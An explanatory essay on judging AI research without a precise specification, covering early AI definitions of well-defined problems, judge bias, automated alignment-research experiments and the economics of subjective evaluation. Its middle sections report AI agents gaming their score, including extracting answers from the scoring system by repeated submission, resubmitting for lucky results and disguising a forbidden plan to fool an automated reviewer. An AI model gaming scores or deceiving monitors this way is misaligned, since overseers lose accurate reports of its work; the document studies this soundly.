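# Judging AI research without a precise task specification

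## What does it mean to judge work without a specification?

Researchers often cannot define a successful result precisely before they have produced it. For example, if a doctoral student asks in October what a good third chapter should contain, the supervisor can offer only generalities, such as a clear point and a fair treatment of the obvious objections. When the draft arrives in March, the supervisor can usually tell within an hour or two whether it is good, and can often find the page where it goes wrong. Some of the reasons are new to the supervisor too, who may never have considered how much of an archive a chapter should quote until a student quoted far too much.

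Companies and public institutes are handing more of their research to AI systems. Sceptics doubt that this can go very far, because much research is ill-defined and nobody can tell a machine exactly what to produce. Others reply that nobody can tell a doctoral student exactly what to produce either. If people can recognise good work, they can reward it and ask for more of it without writing down what makes it good.

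A specification is a statement of what counts as success, written before the work starts and precise enough for someone else to apply. A judge is the person or AI model that assesses an output. Work is judgeable if a judge can reliably assess its quality once it is finished, with or without a specification. The thesis chapter is judgeable even though it has no specification.

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, with little step-by-step direction. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

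Testing whether a judge is reliable requires ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of that judge. Most research has no equivalent of a school exam's answer key, so its judges are hard to test. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests two substitutes. Testers can choose a task that is easy for experts to judge but hard for laypeople, and use the experts' verdicts as ground truth for testing the laypeople. Or they can choose a research problem that other people solved after the AI model's training data ends, so that the testers have the answer but the model wasn't trained on it. In practice, people more often settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, such as citation counts for the value of a paper.

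### Two senses of "ill-defined"

Someone who calls a research problem ill-defined may be using the word in its everyday sense, to mean that nobody wrote the goal down beforehand. In the early literature of artificial intelligence, it meant that there was no test for whether a proposed solution was right.

The older sense goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), he counted a problem as well defined when there is a test for checking any proposed answer. The test must confirm a correct answer in a finite number of steps, but it may run forever on an incorrect one. In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), McCarthy explained that he wrote the paper in 1952 to clarify what the word "problem" means.

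McCarthy expressed the idea using Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. If *f*ₘ(*n*) is the result that machine number *m* produces from the input *n*, then posing a problem means naming a machine *m* and a desired result *r*, and solving it means finding an input *n* for which *f*ₘ(*n*) = *r*. For example, if machine *m* prints 1 exactly when its input is a valid proof of some theorem, then solving the problem with *r* = 1 means finding a proof. The person posing the problem doesn't need to know what the proof will look like. In principle, a machine can solve every such problem that has a solution by trying all the inputs, interleaving the trials so that a computation that never ends does not block the others. McCarthy thought this hopelessly inefficient and compared it to searching for a proof by going through all possible English essays.

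Other founding texts gave the same definition in different words. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, called a problem well-defined if it is possible "to test mechanically" whether an answer is valid. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked for "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six characteristics of a well-structured problem, the first being a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanizable process for applying it.

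Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem resembles the thesis chapter. An architect designing an original house starts with no definite criterion for a good design. Requirements come to mind as the work goes on. For example, the need to keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside becomes relevant only when the architect turns to the heating. Simon also noted that some requirements may never come to mind, and that the finished house may violate one that the architect satisfied earlier and then forgot. Anyone who judges work without a written list can likewise overlook or forget a requirement.

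McCarthy, too, knew that his definition left things out. At the end of the 1956 paper he remarked that some worthwhile problems have more or less satisfactory answers, and no way of deciding in a reasonable time whether a given answer can be improved. Most research papers fit that description. Minsky's partial remedy was to suppose a device that can pick the better of any two attempts. If its choices are transitive, so that an attempt that beats B also beats everything B beats, then one can define progress and ask a machine to do the best it can in the time available. The problem is still not well defined, because the device sets no goal. A supervisor who can say which of two drafts is better does the same job as the device. Minsky also warned that comparing attempts is no better than blind search unless the searcher has some idea of which new attempts are likely to resemble the good ones.

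Read strictly, the old definitions do not cover a supervisor who judges a thesis chapter by reading it. McCarthy assumed that a Turing machine could carry out the test, and Simon wanted a process that one could mechanize. By either definition, a thesis chapter is ill-defined. The reply to the sceptics therefore replaces McCarthy's mechanical test with a judge, but keeps the idea that people can test whether something is a solution even if nobody could have described it in advance.

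Present-day writers differ in how carefully they separate the two senses. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, call a task ill-defined when its goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are unclear or subjective, so that there is no fixed objective standard for success. This definition covers both unclear goals and missing tests, but one of their examples shows that a task can have one without the other. The task is to turn a written description into a diagram in Mermaid notation. Many different diagrams are acceptable for the same description, but a program can check any diagram's syntax, and a judge can rate its logic and completeness separately.

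In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) lists "verifiable" and "well-specified" as separate requirements for tasks in Terminal Bench, which tests AI agents on work at a computer's command line. A task is verifiable if a program can reliably separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. "Make this game more fun" fails because the grading is subjective. His rough check for specification is to have two experts each read the description and write a program to test solutions. The task is well specified if anything that passes one program would also pass the other. Even a well-specified task may not be worth doing, and Bercovich notes that a precise instruction can still be wrong, particularly when an AI system wrote it and nobody examined the details.

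Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, likewise counts easy verification and clear specification among five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task, and observes that the five tend to occur together. This may be why people so often use one word for both verification and specification, since someone who has mostly seen tasks with both properties or neither has little occasion to tell them apart.

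### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In AI safety research, the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" have largely replaced an older pair. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend), distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in November 2024. Bowkis and colleagues describe a crisp task as one with clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. The two are ends of a spectrum, and a single project usually contains some of each. Even work that looks crisp involves small decisions about what to look for, how to read an ambiguous result and how to present it.

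Bowkis and colleagues then divide the fuzzy tasks by how well people judge them. Hardly anyone could write down rules for deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but almost everyone can tell by looking. The example fits the definition a little imperfectly, since reasonable people seldom disagree about buses, but it shows that people can judge a task easily without written criteria. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Wrong research can pass careful review for several reasons, some of them peculiar to AI, but the definition depends on the judges erring in the same direction.

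Errors that differ from judge to judge are noise. Errors that judges share are bias. A little algebra shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a paper has the true quality *q*, and that judge *i* gives it the score

*q* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *b* is an error that all the judges share and *e*ᵢ is the judge's own, as likely to be too high as too low. Averaging the scores of *n* independent judges leaves *q* and *b* untouched, while the typical size of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If individual judges are typically off by two points, a panel of sixteen will be off by about half a point. If all sixteen give two points too many because the paper is fluently written, their average is two points too high, and so is the average of sixteen hundred. Nor would anyone notice from the scores alone, because judges who share a bias can agree with each other very well.

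Disagreement among experts is therefore an incomplete guide to whether they can judge a piece of work, because their judgments may still be right on average. Experts may also agree and all be wrong, which can be detected only by checking their judgments against ground truth.

### Specified or not, judgeable or not

There are four cases, depending on whether a task has a specification and whether people can judge the result.

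| | Judges can assess the finished work reliably | Judges cannot assess the finished work reliably |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification exists** | Prove a stated lemma in a form that a proof-checking program accepts | State, to the nearest percentage point, how often a new AI model would cause serious harm if it ran a power grid for a year |
| **No specification** | Write a good thesis chapter | Decide whether a large and varied body of experiments shows that a new AI model is safe |

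A task can have an exact specification and still have a result that nobody can check. Simon described a clear example in chess. The best move in a position is well defined in principle, but finding it by brute force would mean examining every way the game could continue, and Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search at around 10¹²⁰. Chess programs of the time therefore maximised an approximate score for the position, which was a proxy in the sense above, and a move with the highest score could still lose the game.

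The question about the power grid has a definite answer, but testing it directly would be dangerous, because that would mean putting the model in charge and counting the disasters that followed. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the AI Security Institute, discusses tasks like this, which have no safe feedback from outcomes, and suggests that this may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. The table lists fuzziness and the lack of safe feedback separately, because a completely precise question can still be too dangerous to settle by trial.

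The safety decision in the bottom right-hand corner has neither a specification nor a reliable judge. Bowkis and colleagues call its result an overall safety assessment, a conclusion about how likely an AI system is to be safe, based on a whole body of evidence. Whoever makes the assessment must decide how far laboratory results apply to real use, and how much weight to give ten studies that all rest on the same assumption.

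A task can move from one cell to another. Simon argued that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and depends on the power of the problem solver. The same is true of judges, since a proof that one mathematician cannot follow may be routine for another. Scalable oversight methods, which help people supervise AI on work they could not assess unaided, aim to move tasks from the right-hand column to the left.

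### The argument in steps

Sceptics argue that because nobody can specify the research, nobody can tell whether an AI system has done it well. Their opponents deny that the second claim follows from the first.

1. To delegate research, people need some way of telling good results from bad ones.
2. A specification provides one way. People who can reliably recognise good work once it is finished have another, and for much research they can do so. *This is an empirical premise. It depends on how well experts judge research in their own field, and on whether they judge an AI system's research equally well.*
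3. Such judgements are good enough to select work, and to train an AI system to produce more like it. *This premise is empirical too. Training pushes a system towards whatever its judges approve of, so a bias that does little harm in a single review can do more harm here.*
4. Therefore the lack of a specification is not in itself a barrier to delegating research to AI.

Even if this conclusion is right, some research may be out of reach for other reasons, above all because no judge can assess it. The conclusion assumes that the AI system is not deliberately sabotaging the work, which would be a separate problem.

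Leike is a prominent advocate of delegating research to AI on the grounds that evaluation is easier than generation. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that this holds for many tasks, including alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is more guarded. He calls automated alignment research a "hard fuzzy task" and reports that his group made little progress on such tasks, even though it devoted much of its 2025 work on scalable oversight to them. He concedes that research taste, the ability to tell which questions and results are worth pursuing, may prove hard to automate because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably. He still expects delegation to work. He argues that as long as the AI researcher is at about the human level, people can read and understand its work, since alignment research is their own field. They can let it try many things, filter the findings, and have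 it replicate the most interesting ones several times. Filtering relies on the judges' sense of what is interesting. Replication catches accidental results better than it catches design mistakes, which every repetition would copy.

Bowkis and colleagues criticize such plans but accept part of the argument. They agree that AI models already write well, and they explain that although writing is fuzzy, people can judge it easily, so human feedback provides a reliable training signal. They object to step 2 as it applies to alignment research, where they believe human approval often fails to track correctness. On that view, the problem is that judges may be confidently and unanimously wrong about some of the most important research, not that a specification is missing.

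## Can a research goal be turned into a measurable score?

If judges can all be wrong about a piece of research, people could rely on them less by turning the research goal into a number that a program can compute and telling an AI system to raise it. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two alignment projects that did this, and AI agents outscored human researchers in both. But most research goals are hard to turn into a number, for reasons that predate AI.

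### Why research goals resist specification

Part of research is finding the right question. A history student may set out to explain why a town's weavers went out of business in the 1780s, then learn from the tax records that they stayed in business. The better question is then why everyone thought they had closed. Although the closures never happened, a grader using a specification written in the first week would reward a good explanation of them.

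Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. He thinks a field should keep track of its open problems. But he also thinks predicting which of biology's open problems the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory.

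Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who wrote the post, replied that once people have an insight, they can construct a test for it by finding a problem that nobody could solve without it. Marks's example was the atomic physicists of 1945, who showed that they understood something by causing a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Such a test can confirm a discovery but comes too late to guide the search for it.

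Even people who know what they want may find that writing it down takes as much effort as doing the work. Software engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets a formal specification, but someone has to write the specification first. For a program that sorts a list of names, "the output must be in alphabetical order" is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same names as the input. Those two clauses are enough for sorting, but a payroll system has to handle sick leave, back pay and people who change jobs in the middle of the month. A complete formal description of such a system can be as long as the program and as easy to get wrong.

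### Fields that have a number to raise

Some research fields, which Marks calls "numbers-go-up" fields, use a number to measure progress. For example, people who design language model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They know the measure is imperfect, but they agree that lowering it usually counts as progress. Alignment researchers have no such number. Marks thinks this makes it hard for them to tell which projects are working and leaves the field dependent on the opinions of a few prominent people.

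Marks's proposal concerns alignment auditing, which means searching an AI model for hidden flaws. Researchers would plant a flaw in a model and measure how often an AI agent finds it, with and without a new tool. Because they planted the flaw, they know the correct answer. Building the test is slow, however. Marks estimated that one good test model took eight to twelve months of full-time work, though he thought he could make another in one and a half to three months.

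Ngo objected that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Marks agreed, but said he was defending one particular metric that he had thought about for a long time. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, liked the proposal but worried that the test models would differ too much from the AI systems he considers most dangerous. Marks also lists the risk that a tool that finds planted flaws may not find natural ones.

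### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an alignment problem with a score attached. The problem is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels examples and gets many of them wrong, and the strong model must learn from the labels without learning the mistakes.

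The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a level of performance on test questions, such as the percentage of correct answers. The ceiling is how well the strong model performs if researchers train it on the correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and a new training method brings the strong model to 81%. The method has recovered 21 points of the 30-point gap, so its PGR is 21/30 = 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does only as well as its teacher, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

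Wen and colleagues prepared three sets of two-choice questions: which of two chat replies is better, whether a maths solution is correct, and whether a computer program is correct. The teacher and the student were small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). As a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat questions and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

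Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same questions for five days, or 800 hours in total. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000. People had given each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still almost tripled the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

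The 0.97 probably makes the agents look better than they are. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that this let them use the test set to choose between methods. The agents also tried far more ideas than two people could in a week. A better test is whether the methods work on other kinds of questions. The researchers moved two of them from the chat questions to the maths and coding questions, changing only the settings.

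| | PGR on maths | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | below 0 |

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, since they tested only one idea with one simple way of reading out the model's preferences. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents used to develop them.

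### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR that had little to do with weak-to-strong supervision:

- On the maths questions, they found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. The strong model could follow that rule and ignore its teacher.
- On the coding questions, they worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and which of those groups contained more correct programs.
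- They also wrote tests for the programs, ran them and read off the answer.
- They trained the strong model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next version.
- They extracted answers from the scoring system. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one of them and submitted again. If the PGR rose, the changed answer was right. With 1,000 test questions and the 30-point gap in the example above, one more correct answer raises the PGR by about 0.003, which is enough to give it away.

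None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

Running a program is normally an excellent way to judge whether it works, but it counted as cheating here because the researchers wanted to learn how a strong model can make good use of a weak teacher. The PGR measures only how accurate the strong model's answers are. The researchers also cared how that accuracy was achieved, but they didn't notice that the score left out this requirement until an agent violated it. Simon's architect had similar trouble with forgotten requirements.

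### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is one problem with what Anthropic calls a "single, objective measure of success". *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

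The score resembles the PGR. On each benchmark, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new method closes. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the product of the three scores. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. If it makes no progress on the third, the overall score is zero. Agents therefore gain little by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

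| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
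| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on material the agents had not seen. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark. The gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger. They held for almost every failure in conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool that generates new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The improvement did not carry over when agents worked on only one benchmark, so using several seems to have been important.

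Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw a score for each, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea used the same basic mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

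The comparison also depends on which results are averaged. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The best AI method did only about 20% better than the best human idea. The results are good evidence that inexpensive trial and error works well once there is a score, but weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas than people.

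The score also failed to reflect some damage to the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged these abilities, so that agents couldn't make a model safer by making it useless. But they tested each ability with only 200 to 300 questions, too few to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, and on five failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

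Cheating was less of a problem than in the earlier study. A monitoring program, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the automated reviewer. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues kept the test questions out of the agents' reach, which ruled out some of the earlier tricks. They add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

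### Do such scores miss the hard part?

Computing a PGR requires the correct answers, both to grade the strong model and to find the ceiling. But weak-to-strong supervision matters because people may one day have to train AI systems on questions whose answers they don't know. The experiment hides the answers from the agents, but it still has to use questions that people can already answer. A method may do well on those questions by relying on things that will be missing when nobody knows the answers.

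The August study has a similar limit. Its benchmarks exist because someone had already noticed and described the failures. Chen and colleagues point out that new or very rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to improve. Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. More generally, Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers have to study proxies for it. According to *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, the prospects of automated alignment research may depend partly on whether progress on such proxies carries over to the goals that are hard to measure.

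In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike argues that several areas of alignment research already have usable measures. In others, researchers could write a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each), let AI agents optimise their work against it, and refine it until it is hard to game and the agents produce something interesting. The first rubric does not need to be right, because if an agent earns full marks with bad work, researchers can see which criterion is missing.

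Evidence on gaming suggests that this could take many rounds. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches benchmarks for loopholes. The system found 219 flaws in ten popular tests of AI agents, and on most of the ten it could get a nearly perfect score without solving a single task. Companies use these tests to compare their products, and the people who designed them presumably thought they were sound. Wang and colleagues then extended the system to patch the flaws it finds and search again, which automates Leike's proposal.

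Researchers can also create loopholes by accident. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes one in a set-up where agents worked on Quran recitation data from real users. Some agents found solutions that generalised, while others only maximised the metric. One way to detect the difference is to compare the visible score with a hidden one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) does this with machine-learning tasks that deliberately include an optional shortcut, which raises the public score but ruins performance on the hidden data.

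Optimising a score does not always make gaming worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the software that guides their own work, and a numerical grade determined which versions were kept. On a separate set of programming tasks, the first version gamed the score 55% of the time, a late version 32%, and a version designed by people 39%. The experiment does not show which changes caused the drop, and 32% is still high.

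Leike's reply is convincing for loopholes that people recognise when they see them. To refine a rubric, someone must look at work with a high score and see that it is bad. People did this in the weak-to-strong study when they disqualified entries. They had no written rule against sorting programs by author, but they could tell that it defeated the purpose. Refinement therefore depends on the kind of unwritten judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace. If everyone who reads the work has the same blind spot, revising the rubric will not remove it.

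### What can be scored, and what is lost

In some research, the score and the goal are the same. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a precisely stated theorem graded by a sound proof checker. The checker cannot assess whether the theorem was worth proving, however.

Much engineering research has goals that come close to a measurable score. People can measure whether a program runs faster, or whether a training method makes a model lie less often on a set of test questions. These measures are proxies, and a result deserves more trust if it also holds on a different kind of test. *Alignment via Generalization* recommends checking results against proxies that the AI system did not optimise, as well as against new examples from the same proxy. New examples are not always enough. In the weak-to-strong study, some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data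 also did well on test questions that Wen and colleagues had deliberately made different.

Other parts of research have no obvious score. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research. Epoch AI made the list partly because forecasters tend to track whatever is easiest to measure. Some of the tasks require taste, such as deciding whether a training recipe is worth trying at a larger scale. The result of such a decision may be measurable, but it arrives late, and nobody learns what the rejected options would have achieved.

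A fixed score also gives agents no reward for questioning the score itself. An agent in the weak-to-strong study could earn a higher score by discovering a better training method, but not by showing that the PGR was a poor measure of progress. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. But they expect agents to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only the outcome, so they suggest training agents to make their work easier to understand.

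Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing ideas and running experiments to designing good evaluations. Designing evaluations still requires a lot of reading. Chen and colleagues checked about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before accepting a benchmark. In some of the benchmarks they accepted, a language model grades free-form answers.

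## Why does delegating research depend on judging the results?

People delegate research to save time, but they use some of that time to check the results. Suppose the head of a laboratory asks an AI system to explain a puzzling measurement and finds forty explanations the next morning. Somebody has to pick out the few worth pursuing and, if a promising one has a flaw, find it so that the system can try again. After a few months of checking, the head of the laboratory will also have learned that the system is usually right about statistics and often wrong about chemistry. People can also use their judgments to train the system.

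None of this requires a specification, but all of it takes time, and it goes wrong if the verdicts are wrong.

### The arithmetic of accepting work

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are good, *s* the chance that a judge accepts a good one, and *f* the chance that the judge accepts a bad one. The share of accepted work that is good is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are good, and the judge accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The judge then accepts 80 good outputs and 90 bad ones. Only 47% of the accepted work is good, even though the judge was right about 89% of the outputs.

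If judging takes two hours per output, the judge spends 2/0.08 = 25 hours for each good result accepted. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects both figures.

| Case | Share of accepted work that is good | Hours of judging per good result accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (*p* = 0.1, *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) | 47% | 25 |
| The judge accepts every good output (*s* = 1) | 53% | 20 |
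| The judge accepts only 1% of bad outputs (*f* = 0.01) | 90% | 25 |
| Half of the outputs are good (*p* = 0.5) | 89% | 5 |
| Only 2% of the outputs are good (*p* = 0.02) | 14% | 125 |
| Two independent judges must both accept | 88% | 37 |

When most outputs are bad, accepting fewer bad ones helps much more than missing fewer good ones. Advice on revision and knowing whom to trust also help, because they improve the outputs. If the head of the laboratory sends the system only the kinds of question it usually gets right, *p* rises and judging becomes easier and more reliable.

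In the last row, the second judge reads only what the first has accepted. The improvement depends on the two judges making their mistakes independently. If both accept the same bad papers, the second reading takes extra time but the share stays at 47%.

Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how long the work would take otherwise. Someone who could produce a good result in 20 hours should not spend 25 hours looking for one. If they would need 100 hours, delegating seems to save 75, but that leaves out the time lost to bad results they accept. In the starting case, they accept 1.125 bad results for every good one. If acting on a bad result wastes 40 hours, these mistakes add 45 hours, bringing the total to 70. If *f* is 1%, they add only 4.5 hours, and the total is about 30.

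The time spent judging and the consequences of misjudging mattered less when the work itself was expensive. If a human assistant spends 50 hours on each output, getting one good accepted result takes 625 hours of the assistant's time and 25 hours of judging, so judging is about 4% of the labour. If an AI system produces the same outputs for a few dollars each, almost all of the remaining burden comes from judging and misjudging. Cheap production may also lower *p*, because people submit things they would once have thought not worth writing.

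### Paying for work that no outsider can assess

Employers often delegate work they can't specify, and economists have studied how they pay for it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) begins with companies that "got what they paid for". Heinz gave its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, so the managers shifted the dates of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. Sears paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs customers authorised, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need.

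Many companies therefore combine measures of output with a supervisor's opinion. At Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, workers earned about half their income from the number of pieces they produced. The other half was a bonus based on a supervisor's rating of factors such as dependability, quality and ideas.

In Baker and colleagues' model, a worker's effort affects both the real contribution to the company and a measurable proxy for it. The proxy's response to effort varies from day to day, so hard work may improve the contribution but hardly move the proxy, or a little effort may move the proxy a great deal. If the company can pay only for the proxy, the best bonus is 1/(1 + *v*) of the value of the contribution, where *v* is the variance in how strongly the proxy responds to effort (scaled so that its average response is 1). The worker should receive the full value when *v*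 = 0, but only a quarter when *v* = 3, because a stronger incentive would too often reward the wrong thing.

A bonus based on the supervisor's opinion avoids this problem, but no court can enforce it, so the company can call good work bad and keep the money. The risk to its reputation deters this only if the bonus is small enough that the company would lose more from broken trust than it would save by cheating once. An almost perfect objective measure can make such a bonus unworkable, because a company that breaks its word can switch to the objective measure and lose very little.

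In Baker and colleagues' main model, employer and worker agree on how good the work was. MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, allowed them to disagree, and found that the best contract then varies pay less than it would if an outsider could verify performance. His earlier paper, *A Note on the Optimality of Bonus Pay* (1999), describes such a contract. The employer pays a bonus for acceptable work, and pays a penalty if it gives a bad verdict that the worker disputes. The penalty can't go to the worker, who would then gain by disputing every bad verdict, so the money is lost. Less is lost when the two sides agree more often.

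Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, found a mistake in MacLeod's proof that the worker's pay should depend only on the employer's opinion. They showed that this conclusion can be wrong, for example when the worker has more precise information about the work than the employer does, as hired experts often do. MacLeod and Tan (2016) found that contracts for experts such as physicians and financial advisers are considerably more complex to design.

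Much of this literature's concern with broken promises doesn't apply to delegating to an AI system, because nobody has to convince it that a bonus will arrive. But the work is still hard to assess, and this gets harder as the organisation grows. Baker and colleagues describe a law firm, a composite of real ones, whose three founders at first divided the profits as they saw fit. They knew everyone's work well enough to persuade partners who complained. Decades later, a committee divided the profits, but it knew too little about each partner and came to rely on billable hours and fees collected. A research institute that produces more than its leaders can read may be tempted to count papers for the same reason.

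Baker and colleagues also suggest why universities leave tenure decisions to committees. A candidate can please one professor by working on that professor's favourite topics, but it is harder to exploit several professors' prejudices at once if those prejudices differ. A panel of copies of one AI model would offer less protection.

### When the buyer never finds out

So far the employer could see how good the work was, but some buyers can't judge what they bought even after using it. Economists call such purchases credence goods. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, extending an older classification into search goods and experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, because the buyer can inspect them in the shop, and wine as an example of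 an experience good, because the buyer finds out how good it is by drinking it.

Car repairs are the standard example of a credence good. A driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). The mechanic may have done more than was necessary, or charged for work that wasn't done. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* cites a survey which estimated that more than half of American car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may be healthier than other people, but they are also harder to persuade to have an operation.

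Research includes all of these kinds of goods. A computer-checked proof resembles a search good, since the buyer can run the checker before accepting it. A new battery design is more like an experience good, because people who use the battery will learn how long it lasts. The following kinds of research are closer to credence goods:

- **Searches that find nothing.** If an auditor reports no hidden flaws in an AI model, the model may be sound or the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. The report can read the same either way.
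- **Literature reviews for newcomers.** Readers who don't know the literature can't see what is missing.
- **Estimates of what would have happened otherwise.** If every school in a country adopts a reform in the same year, nobody can observe how the pupils would have done without it.
- **Assessments of rare disasters.** Ten quiet years are what one would expect if a system is safe, but also if it has a 5% chance of disaster each year and has been fairly lucky.

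The classification depends on the buyer as well as the work. A specialist may notice within minutes that a literature review leaves out the most important paper.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer are mainly concerned with dishonest sellers, but a customer who can't detect fraud can't detect an honest mistake either. They begin with the common advice to ask a mechanic for the old part. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, though only a customer who can recognise a worn part can tell whether the replacement was necessary. Similarly, code, data and experiment logs can show that an AI system ran the experiments it reports, but seeing that a different experiment was needed takes expertise.

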